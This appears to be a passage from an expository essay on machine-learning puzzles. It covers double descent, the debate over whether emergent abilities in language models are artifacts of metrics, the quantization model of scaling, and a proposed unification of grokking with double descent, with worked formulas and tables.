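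Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, worked out the average effect for large problems. Let γ be the number of parameters p divided by the number of examples n, r² the sum of the squared true weights, and σ² the variance of the noise. If the features are independent and equally variable, the expected squared error on new inputs, measured against the noiseless answer, approaches

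σ²·γ/(1 − γ) when γ is below 1

r²·(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ is above 1

The part with r² is bias, the error that would remain if one averaged the predictions over many draws of the noise. It arises because n examples can determine the weights in only n of the p directions, and the minimum-norm solution sets the weights to zero in the others. The part with σ² is variance, the error that comes from fitting the noise. For each direction in which the training inputs vary, let s be the amount by which they vary. The variance is then σ²/n times the sum of 1/s over those directions. Near the threshold there are barely enough examples to cover every direction, so s is close to zero in some of them and 1/s is very large. Adding features beyond the threshold makes the smallest values of s larger again.

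With r² = 4 and σ² = 1, the formulas give the following errors. The last column shows the effect of a penalty on large weights.

| Parameters per example (γ) | Bias | Variance | Error | Error with the best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1.40 |
| 1.1 | 0.36 | 10 | 10.36 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 0.25 | 3.45 | 3.38 |

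Always predicting zero would give an error of 4, so a model near the threshold is much worse than no model. We can also read the table with the number of parameters fixed at 100. The error is then 3 with 50 examples, about 10 with 91, and 1 with 200, so collecting 41 more examples can more than triple the error. Nakkiran studied this case in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019).

In these formulas, σ² multiplies the term that explodes, so label noise strengthens the peak. Without noise, this model would have no peak. But Hastie and colleagues show that any part of the answers that the model's features cannot capture acts as additional noise, which may be why Belkin's team saw peaks without adding wrong labels.

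In the table, the error in the second descent never falls below the minimum of the first, unlike in Belkin's experiments. Hastie and colleagues get a lower second descent by changing the assumptions about the data. For example, if each feature is a noisy measurement of a few hidden variables, extra features help average out the measurement noise, and the error can keep falling as the model grows.

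Their results apply most directly to neural networks whose weights hardly change during training, because such networks behave almost like linear models. Networks normally learn their own features, and Hastie and colleagues warn that this could change the results considerably.

### What a penalty does to the peak

Ridge regression adds the L2 penalty, λ times the squared norm of the weights, to the average squared error on the training set. In the example with two features, adding a tenth of the squared norm to the sum of squared errors moves the weights from 0 and 2 to about 0.95 and 1.05. The model no longer fits the noisy answer exactly, so it is far more accurate.

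For the setting in the table, Hastie and colleagues prove that the best penalty is λ = σ²·γ/r². This penalty removes the peak, as the last column shows. The error at the threshold is 1.56 instead of growing without limit. An engineer can choose λ without knowing σ² or r² by leaving out each training example in turn, predicting it from the rest and keeping the λ that predicts best. In large problems, this leads to the same error.

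So the peak appears when nothing limits how closely models fit their training data, and a plot of well-tuned models of the same sizes would not have been puzzling. Jeffares and van der Schaar also argue that common practices such as early stopping are enough to suppress double descent, which may be why it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

### Two kinds of size on one axis

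In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) revisited the experiments in which Belkin's team had found double descent outside neural networks. They looked at the horizontal axis and mostly left the models unchanged, whereas penalties change the models.

One of these used decision trees. A decision tree sorts examples into groups, called leaves, through a series of questions, and predicts the average training label in the leaf where a new example lands. Belkin's team first let a single tree have more and more leaves. Once it fitted the data there was nothing left to split, so they continued along the same axis, which they described as a hybrid, by averaging more and more full-grown trees. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. When they added leaves to a fixed number of trees, the error fell and then either rose or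 levelled off, and when they added trees with a fixed number of leaves, it only fell. The second descent began exactly where the experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier moved the peak or removed it. Curth and colleagues found the same in boosting, a method in which each small tree corrects the errors of those before it.

In linear regression, Curth and colleagues found that a switch happens without the experimenter making it. They proved that beyond the threshold, the minimum-norm solution makes the same predictions as a two-step procedure. The first step condenses all the features into n combinations without using the labels, and the second fits an ordinary regression to those combinations. Each new feature therefore adds a weight to be fitted until the threshold is reached, after which the number of fitted weights stays at n and new features only improve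 the combinations.

They controlled the two steps independently, which let them put the peak wherever they liked, produce several peaks, and get a second descent in models that never fitted their training data perfectly. That last result is strong evidence that reaching the interpolation threshold doesn't cause the second descent, at least in these methods.

The kind of error plotted on the vertical axis also matters. Statisticians traditionally tested a model on the same inputs it had been trained on, with freshly measured answers. All models that fit the training set perfectly make the same predictions on those inputs, so the error in such a test cannot fall further past the threshold. Curth and colleagues suggest this is one reason earlier statisticians did not report double descent.

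### Counting effective parameters

Separating the axes by hand requires a new analysis for every method. Curth and colleagues therefore adapted an older statistical measure, the effective number of parameters. It applies to any method whose prediction for an input x can be written as a weighted sum of the training labels:

prediction = s₁·y₁ + s₂·y₂ + … + sₙ·yₙ

The effective number of parameters is n times the sum of the n squared weights s, averaged over a chosen set of inputs. If every prediction copies a single training label, the sum is 1 and the model has n effective parameters. If every prediction averages ten labels equally, the sum is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 and the model has n/10. A forest can therefore be simpler than one of its trees. If it averages ten trees that each copy a different label, it has ten times as many leaves as one tree but a tenth of the effective parameters.

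The older measure used the training inputs. In linear regression beyond the threshold, it stays at n because the model predicts each training example's label exactly. Curth and colleagues calculated the measure on test inputs, where it falls as the model grows. When they plotted test error against it for trees, boosting and linear regression, the second descent folded back and the curves were U-shaped.

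The measure of effective parameters is tied to the variance of predictions, so it is more than an axis chosen to restore a U-shape. If the noise has variance σ² and the weights s are fixed, the variance of a prediction is exactly σ² times the sum of the squared weights. The variance column in the table is therefore also the number of effective parameters per training example. At 5, 2 and 1.1 raw parameters per example, the model has 0.25, 1 and 10 effective parameters per example and errors of 3.45, 3 and 10.36, so error plotted against effective parameters is U-shaped.

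The number of effective parameters tracks variance but not bias, so it does not determine the error by itself. In the same calculation, models with 0.5 and 2 raw parameters per example have equally many effective parameters, but their errors are 1 and 3. They lie on different U-shaped curves because the larger model misses half of the signal.

### Effective parameters in neural networks

Curth and colleagues left deep networks for later. A neural network's prediction is not a weighted sum of its training labels, but *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) approximates it as one. A single training step changes the weights so little that its effect on a prediction is nearly linear. With a squared-error loss, that effect depends on the training labels minus the network's current predictions. Adding up the effects of all the steps turns the final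 prediction into a weighted sum of the labels, plus a term that depends on the starting weights.

They then trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, and found double descent as they made the layer wider. The number of effective parameters kept rising when measured on training images, but on test images it rose only up to the interpolation threshold and then fell. By this measure, the largest networks had learned simpler functions than those at the threshold, at least on new images.

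Calculating effective parameters requires the test images but not their labels. This is a necessary safeguard but a weak one, because the count of prime-valued weights doesn't need the labels either. More importantly, Jeffares and colleagues took the definition from the work on trees and regression. The effective parameter count on the test images could have kept rising with width, which would have been strong evidence against the measure.

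The method is less developed as a forecasting tool. Curth and colleagues used it to choose between boosting models that all fitted their training data perfectly, and the ones it selected generalised well, but they call this evidence anecdotal. For neural networks, the calculation requires a record of the whole training run, including the slope of the prediction with respect to every weight, for every training and test example at every step, which is too much computation for very large networks. The method is also accurate only with small learning rates, and the analysis of double descent covers only networks with a single output and a squared-error loss. Above all, the method is applied after training, so it can show that a wide network has learned a smoother function but not why training produced that function.

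No one has shown that neural networks have two separate kinds of size, as forests do, but experiments on averaging give a hint that they might. Cheng and Spiegel trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent label noise and found the usual peak in test loss. They also added random noise to the training steps to get many networks that were roughly a sample of all those the data made plausible. When they averaged these networks' predictions, the test loss had no pronounced peak.

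They repeated the experiment with random labels, where the best possible prediction gives each of the ten classes a probability of one tenth, for a loss of about 2.303. At the peak, ordinary networks had an average loss of 8.659, while the averaged predictions had a loss of 2.303. The random labels contained nothing useful to learn, but each ordinary network made confident predictions based on its own accidental fit. This suggests that much of the peak comes from relying on one fitted network when many different ones fit equally well. Averaging trees helped for a similar reason.

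### Wilson's case against the mystery

Some researchers think double descent should never have surprised anyone. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that it isn't unique to neural networks and doesn't conflict with what theorists already knew about generalisation. His main idea is the soft inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that rules none of them out. One of his examples is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150 and a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power. It fits a line if the data lie on one, but it can also fit pure noise, so the number of coefficients, 151, is a poor guide to how it will behave.

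To make this precise, he uses bounds on test error that have existed for decades. In one of them, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √[(log(1/P) + log(1/δ)) / 2n]

where P is the probability that one assigned to the learned function before seeing the data. If one gives short descriptions a higher probability, log(1/P) depends on the size of the file into which the trained network can be compressed. Take a network that fits 50,000 examples perfectly and compresses to 1,000 bytes. With 95 per cent confidence, its test error is at most about 24 per cent. At 500 bytes the limit drops to about 17 per cent. The number of weights does not appear in the formula. Real networks do not compress quite so well, but Wilson cites a guarantee of at most 16.6 per cent error on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

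He explains double descent by the choice of solutions available: small models have to use whatever fits the data, whereas large ones have many perfect fits to choose from. Most of these, he argues, are flat, meaning that small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, and flat solutions are more compressible. As the model grows, flat solutions take up more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to find one. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a set that fitted the training data. These networks generalised competitively, so the preference for simple solutions cannot come only from gradient descent.

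Wilson measures flatness by effective dimensionality, which is a different quantity from Curth's effective parameters. It is the sum of

h/(h + α)

over all directions in the space of weights, where h is how sharply the loss curves in that direction and α is a constant. He shows it rising to the threshold and falling afterwards, both in a ResNet-18 and in a linear model. Wilson and two co-authors had already used the measure in a 2020 paper, and Curth and colleagues objected in 2023 that it cannot explain double descent in linear regression because it does not fall beyond the threshold. For plain least squares the algebra supports them. Adding a feature never lowers any of the n nonzero values of h, so with α fixed the sum can't go down. A fall requires something else to change with the size of the model, such as the scale of the features. Their objection leaves the result for ResNet-18 untouched,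 but it weakens the claim that one explanation covers linear models and neural networks alike.

The bounds are upper limits on error, so they can show that a compressible network must do well, but a high limit at the threshold doesn't imply that the network there does badly. They therefore explain the low error of large networks better than the peak. Wilson also grants that it is an open question why larger networks tend toward compressible solutions. Cheng and Spiegel, writing more than a year later, still describe double descent in modern deep learning as poorly understood, although its explanation in simple models is settled.

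Jeffares and van der Schaar largely share Wilson's view of parameter counting, but they value the puzzle more. They point out that it inspired new methods and made researchers re-examine principles they had taken for granted. Wilson's own account of the history supports this. If specialists had the right tools for decades while textbooks kept warning against models with no training error, something had to prompt people to reconcile the two.

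### Whether dissolving a puzzle explains it

"Double descent" has been used for two different claims. One is that test error rises and then falls as the number of parameters grows, and the other is that models improve again as they become more complex, contrary to the textbook account. Curth and colleagues give good reason to reject the second claim for trees, boosting and linear regression, since complexity in the relevant sense was falling as these models improved again. But rejecting the claim doesn't explain why it seemed true. Similarly, someone who learns that a stick standing in water is straight has one puzzle fewer, but still needs the law of refraction to understand why it looks bent.

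For trees and linear regression, researchers have the equivalent of that law. The first sentence is true and follows from how averaging works and from the formulas for variance. By Friedman's count this is clear progress, because a supposed exception to the U-shape becomes a consequence of facts that statisticians accepted anyway. The explanation also let Curth and colleagues move the peak at will.

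In deep networks, the gain from redrawing the plot is smaller. It removes the apparent contradiction with the textbook, but researchers must then accept that wider networks, trained in the ordinary way, settle on smoother functions. They have measured this in several ways but have not derived it. The question is now why training large networks produces simple functions, rather than why complex networks generalise. This is a better question because it concerns the training process, where an experimenter can intervene.

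## Check whether the scoring makes the puzzle, as with emergent abilities

Critics suspect that the puzzle of emergent abilities comes from the vertical axis, which shows a score that researchers chose, whereas the problem in double descent was mostly with the horizontal axis.

Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. One of their examples is two- and three-digit arithmetic, which was still hard for language models in 2022. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, where the score jumped. For Google's LaMDA models, the jump came at 68 billion. Another example shows how badly extrapolation could mislead people. Even at 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than chance at telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that its design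 was the cause, but Google's PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion without the major changes they had proposed.

Wei and colleagues also considered whether the scoring caused the apparent emergence. On six tasks, larger models gave the right answer a higher probability even while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought the scoring was at best a partial explanation, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps that could earn partial credit.

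### How steady progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion into a formula. A language model writes its answer as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, or single digits in a sum. Its loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct one. If the loss falls smoothly as models grow, p rises smoothly. But many benchmarks give credit only if all L tokens of an answer are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

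chance of a perfect answer = p^L

expected number of wrong tokens = L·(1 − p)

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Expected wrong tokens | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 59.9% |

Each 0.1 increase in p removes one wrong token. The first increase adds half a percentage point to the all-or-nothing score, and the last adds 24 points.

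Small tests and widely spaced model sizes exaggerate the effect. At p = 0.5, a model gets one answer in 1,024 right, so it would score exactly zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. Schaeffer and colleagues could query GPT-3 in only four sizes, and the largest was 26 times as big as the next, so any rise between those two would look sudden.

Multiple-choice questions have a different kind of threshold. If there are two options and the model's probability for the right one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its mark goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which in this case is the squared difference between 1 and that probability, only improves from 0.26 to 0.24. This partly answers the point about classification tasks.

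### Three tests of the metric argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they rescored the same answers by counting how many tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct them, the jump disappeared. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under all-or-nothing scoring. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as p^L implies, although they acknowledge that its assumption of independent errors is false.

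"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, two all-or-nothing scores accounted for over 92 per cent of the cases. Rescoring LaMDA's outputs with the Brier score made the jumps selected for the test disappear. This is stronger evidence than the 92 per cent share, which would mean little if most of the tasks used those two scores anyway.

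For the last test, they tried to produce emergence in image networks, where they knew of no reports of it. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then scored the networks by counting only the photographs whose error was below a cutoff. With some cutoffs, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with networks that recognise handwritten characters by giving credit only for several correct answers in a row.

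Changing the score while leaving the networks alone proves that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some of the reported abilities appear to be mirages, not that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that remain under finer scores

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. Pretraining loss is the average loss on the text from which a language model first learns. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

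On eight of the sets, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which contain exam questions and mathematical word problems, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which it began to improve. Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for the two sets of exam questions using the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the turning point remained.

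They also replied to the LaMDA result. On a test with four options per question, each right equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better). A model that always gives each option a quarter scores 0.75, which is half as much, even though neither model's answers depend on the questions. A finer score can therefore improve smoothly because it measures something other than the ability. They estimated that only the largest LaMDA model beat the guessing baseline on the four tasks that Schaeffer's team had rescored, though they had to infer how that team had scaled the scores.

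However, Du and colleagues found that performance began to climb gradually once the loss fell below the threshold. They have good evidence that some abilities have a starting point, but much less evidence that they arrive suddenly. The threshold of 2.2 also applies only to the text and tokenizer they used. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a toy task, where abilities appeared at nearly the same loss in all but the smallest model.

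*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) questioned the habit of training one model at each size. The team trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds per size. (A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.) At many sizes the distribution of results had two peaks, one for networks that had learned a method that carried over to longer numbers and one for networks that had not. The share of networks that succeeded rose gradually with size.

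Single runs show jumps when each network either succeeds or fails outright. Suppose that successful networks score 90 and the others 0, and that the share of successes rises from 20 to 40, 60 and 80 per cent over four sizes. The average score rises steadily, from 18 to 36, 54 and 72, but the most common score is 0 at the two smaller sizes and 90 at the two larger ones. A researcher who trains one network per size will probably see a similar jump.

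The two peaks remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so the scoring had not created the difference between the networks. But an ability that seems to require a certain size may be possible in smaller networks and just unlikely. The first successes appeared abruptly in networks with three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

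Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so they took a trained model with half a billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and reset its last layers to random values 80 times. They retrained each copy on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the mixture, one group of copies scored near zero and another scored at least 25 per cent, the level of guessing. The distribution of the copies' loss on the questions also had two peaks. But the low group had failed to answer in the required format, so this experiment is mainly evidence about learning to pick A, B, C or D, and less about knowledge. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports similar randomness in language models trained from scratch with ten seeds per size. In those models, abilities appeared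 sharply when a model learned which earlier words to attend to for the task.

### When the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters

Snell, Wallace and colleagues object in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that people care about an all-or-nothing score in many practical and policy settings. For example, a payment doesn't arrive if one digit of the account number is wrong. If a model could harm people only by completing every step of a long plan, its developer needs to know when it will complete them all. The average quality of the steps matters only insofar as it helps predict this.

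If the success rate were exactly p^L, the clue would be enough, since one could forecast p and raise it to the power of L. But a small error in p becomes a much larger proportional error in p^L. For an answer of 100 tokens, a forecast of p = 0.95 implies a success rate of 0.6 per cent. If p turns out to be 0.97, the rate is 4.8 per cent, about eight times as high.

Schaeffer and colleagues distinguished two parts of the puzzle, sharpness and unpredictability. Their re-description accounts well for the sharpness in the tasks they tested. Unpredictability is harder to remove, because a smooth curve can still be difficult to extrapolate. In a 2024 follow-up, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and others still treated forecasting particular abilities as an open problem.

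### Smooth scaling as many small jumps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose a re-description that runs the other way. Schaeffer's team explains apparent jumps by smooth progress underneath, and Michaud's team explains smooth progress by jumps underneath. They make three assumptions:

1. Predicting text takes a large number of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta, and a network has either learned a given one or not.
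2. Networks learn the most useful quanta first.
3. The frequency with which text calls for each quantum follows a power law, so that the k-th most common is needed with a probability proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

In the simplest version, each prediction needs one quantum. Let the loss be a where the network has the quantum it needs and b where it doesn't. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of

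a + (b − a)·(share of predictions that need a later quantum)

Adding up the tail of the power law shows that this share is roughly proportional to n^−α. With α = 1, for example, it is 5.8 per cent after 10 quanta, 3.0 per cent after 20 and 1.5 per cent after 40. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size N of the network, and

loss − a ∝ N^−α

This is the smooth curve that researchers observe, although every step along it is a small jump.

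A similar argument covers data. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, D examples are enough to learn a number of quanta proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). With a further assumption about learning speed, the same exponent applies to the number of training steps. The model is therefore testable, because measurements of how loss falls with size can be used to calculate how it should fall with data or training time.

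Michaud and colleagues first built a dataset to fit the assumptions. It contained 500 small puzzles, some far more frequent than others. To solve each one, a network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular binary digits was odd or even. Networks learned each puzzle suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss followed a power law. So the mechanism can work, at least on data designed for it.

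The evidence is weaker in real language models. Michaud and colleagues examined the Pythia models, an open family of different sizes trained on the same text. The loss dropped sharply at one model size for some tokens, but for most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens draw on several quanta. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since enough small jumps can add up to any smooth improvement. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything is discrete, and concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation.

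A more demanding test compared two exponents. The loss of the Pythia models fell as they grew, with an exponent of α = 0.083, so under the quantization model, the frequencies of the quanta should fall with an exponent of about 1.08. To estimate these frequencies, Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly they would change the smallest model's weights in training. The sizes of the groups fell with an exponent of 1.24. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the predicted exponent, but also with many others.

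Later work has found problems with the details. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) supports the third assumption by deriving the power law of frequencies from more basic assumptions. But its own model suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can identify quanta only after training, that these quanta often don't match any skill a person would recognise, and that the model usually leaves out how one skill builds on another.

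Researchers still use it because it yields formulas. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a law in which the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text is available. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why an architecture that can express more kinds of computation should improve faster with scale. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites more evidence of hidden jumps, from a study that split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that weren't visible in the average.

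Michaud and colleagues suggested training several networks at each size, with different random seeds, to check whether a sharp drop in loss on a token is genuine. If the average loss over seeds fell smoothly, the drop might be noise. Zhao and colleagues' results complicate this test, because average performance can rise smoothly even when each network either has the ability or lacks it.

### Who can forecast an ability

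The metric argument correctly predicted how rescoring, extra questions and longer answers would change GPT-3's results, but it did not predict when any model would acquire an ability. Du and colleagues found that their link between loss and performance mostly held for Meta's LLaMA models on six tasks. They found the threshold for exam questions only by training models that crossed it. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting an ability from how often that ability would help predict the training text, but they did not try this.

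Snell and colleagues took on the hard case, in which every available model is still guessing. They noticed that fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples of the task, makes an ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples make it appear earlier. They described performance by

performance = A·max(E − loss, 0) + B

where B is the level of guessing, A the rate of improvement and E the pretraining loss at which improvement begins. E depends on the number D of fine-tuning examples:

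E = k·(log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants to fit (this α is unrelated to the one in the quanta model). After measuring E for several values of D, one can extrapolate to the handful of examples that a user would put in a prompt.

They fitted the formula to partly trained versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On four benchmarks, they predicted the point where models begin to succeed to within 0.1 units of loss. For MMLU, they used models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first model to succeed, and for a set of mathematical word problems, 3.9 times less. For the other two benchmarks, the difference was only about twofold. These results are slightly weaker evidence than a blind forecast would be, because the larger models already existed and the team compared several formulas on the same four benchmarks.

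The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16 per cent of the problems in a difficult programming benchmark. Snell and colleagues also predicted that a version trained on the same data would begin to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no such model to test. They note that OpenAI had forecast performance at 1,000 times the computation, but for tasks on which small models already had some success.

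Forecasting task performance from pretraining loss alone has a poor record. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing results and found that task performance closely followed the expected linear trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, had more success by replacing loss on general text with another finer score. They feed a model an expert's solution and measure how closely the model's predictions match it, token by token. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still give the crucial steps a high probability once it has read the steps before them. From early in a training run, they forecast accuracy up to 18 times further ahead in computation, with about half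 the error of existing methods.

They also ranked 18 models from six families on difficult reasoning tests. Combinations of their measures had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order (1 is perfect agreement), while loss on general web text reached only 0.36. This does not contradict the finding by Du and colleagues, who held the training text and the architecture fixed. Patel's team selected the combinations on four benchmarks and tested them on two others, which reduces the risk that they fit only because there were 80 measures to choose from.

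Developers also train models further after pretraining, which can greatly improve their performance. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates how well the best models at a given level of computation are likely to perform, instead of forecasting a single score. That upper limit is often more useful for safety.

The most precise forecasts come from looking inside the network. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) studied induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. Induction relies on a simpler component that keeps track of the previous token. Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in their seeds, and used when this component formed to forecast when induction would appear. The rank correlation was 0.977, and the forecast typically came about 15 per cent of the training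 run before induction appeared.

Howe then designed an artificial language in which the simpler component was useful on its own, and blocked induction in ten runs. The component formed anyway, so the warning was false every time. A rule that combined several parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. A reliable precursor can thus fail when conditions change, and knowing the mechanism helped to fix the warning. But the method works only for abilities whose precursors researchers have already identified, and Howe has shown it only in small models.

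## Check whether the link adds anything, as with grokking and double descent

The researchers who discovered grokking saw the test loss fall a second time, but they considered grokking distinct from double descent because the networks generalised so long after fitting the training set. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) argued in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* that the two are instances of the same phenomenon.

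The first claim is that grokking and epoch-wise double descent both occur when a network quickly learns patterns that generalise badly, then slowly learns patterns that generalise well, and training ends up favouring the slower ones. Epoch-wise double descent appears as a single network trains for more epochs, or passes through the training set. The second claim is that model size works like training time, so the same succession of patterns appears across a series of ever larger networks.

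### A model made of patterns

For Davies and colleagues, a pattern is any mechanism by which a network gets answers right, such as a rule of thumb or a memorised list. The chance that a pattern classifies a training example correctly at time t follows an S-shaped curve:

p(t) = c / (1 + e^(−a·(t − b)))

where c is the pattern's ceiling, a its learning speed and b the time at which it is halfway to the ceiling. The network gets a training example right if at least one pattern does. With two patterns that succeed independently,

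training accuracy = 1 − (1 − p₁)·(1 − p₂)

Each pattern also has a generalisation score g, the share of unseen examples on which it works. If several patterns succeed on an example, the model averages their scores, unless one pattern is "preferred", in which case only that one counts. The preference stands for whatever inclines training towards some solutions over others. If the second pattern is preferred,

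test accuracy = p₂·g₂ + p₁·(1 − p₂)·g₁

Suppose the first pattern is memorisation, with a ceiling of 1, a speed of 2, a midpoint at 3,000 steps and a score of 0.01, which is about chance if there are 97 possible answers. The second is a general rule with a ceiling of 1, a speed of 0.1, a midpoint at 100,000 steps and a score of 1. With t in thousands of steps, the formulas give:

| Steps | Memorisation (p₁) | General rule (p₂) | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
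|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 50% | 0.0% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| 50,000 | 100% | 0.7% | 100% | 1.7% |
| 80,000 | 100% | 11.9% | 100% | 12.8% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 50.0% | 100% | 50.5% |
| 120,000 | 100% | 88.1% | 100% | 88.2% |
| 150,000 | 100% | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

This is a grokking curve, but the last column is almost identical to the column for the general rule, and the delay comes from the assumed midpoint. The curve also depends on the preference. Without it, the model would average the two scores once both patterns were complete, and test accuracy would stop at 50.5 per cent.

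To get double descent, Davies and colleagues add a fast heuristic that generalises well but works on only some examples. Suppose that the heuristic covers 60 per cent of examples and generalises perfectly, that memorisation covers all of them and never generalises, and that the slow rule, again preferred, covers 80 per cent and generalises perfectly. Test accuracy first reaches 60 per cent. When memorisation is complete, accuracy averages one half on the examples that both patterns cover and zero on the rest, so overall accuracy drops to 30 per cent. The slow rule then gets 80 per cent of the examples right, and accuracy on the remaining 20 per cent is still 30 per cent, which brings the total to 86 per cent. If the heuristic instead covers no examples and the slow rule covers all of them, test accuracy goes from 0 to 0 to 100 per cent, which is grokking. In this model, the two puzzles differ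 only in the maximum coverage of the heuristic and the slow rule.

Each pattern has four adjustable numbers, so the grokking example uses eight and the double descent example twelve, plus the choice of a preferred pattern. Davies and colleagues picked values that produce the right shapes rather than estimating them from trained networks. The model excludes a fall in training accuracy, because every S-curve only rises. But it excludes very little about test accuracy, so the argument is not stringent in Kitcher's sense. If thirty patterns with a score of 0.8 join ten complete patterns with an average score of 0.2, the average rises to 0.65, and a later batch can pull it down again. With enough patterns, the model could fit a test curve that rose and fell many times.

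### Division modulo 97

The experiments support the claims more strongly than the model does. Davies and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, and a divided by b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b.

To test the second claim, they varied the width of the networks and trained each for 400,000 steps. As the width grew, the test loss fell a little, rose steeply around the width at which the networks could fit the training set, and then fell fast. Test accuracy caught up with training accuracy only at much larger widths. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) credits them with the first demonstration of this "model-wise grokking".

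Davies and colleagues also explained why test accuracy briefly rises above chance early in training, a detail visible in the original plots of grokking that nobody had discussed. They traced it to the rule that zero divided by anything is zero, which the network learns almost at once. At the peak, the network answered 96 test questions correctly, compared with the 48 expected from guessing alone. If half of the 9,312 possible divisions were held out, a network that had learned only this rule would get about 96 right, 48 with zero as the dividend and another 48 by lucky guesses among the remaining 4,608.

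Accuracy on the other divisions then fell below chance, probably because of how the table is built. Dividing a nonzero number by each of the 96 possible divisors gives 96 different answers. If the network has seen an answer with a certain dividend in training, that answer is never right for the same dividend in the test set, so a network that falls back on familiar answers does worse than one that guesses at random.

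The zero rule is a modest success for the link, because the comparison with double descent gave researchers a reason to look for a fast heuristic in grokking. But it was not a strict prediction, because if there had been no early rise, researchers could have fit the model to that result by setting the heuristic's ceiling to zero.

### Bricks, rocks and objects

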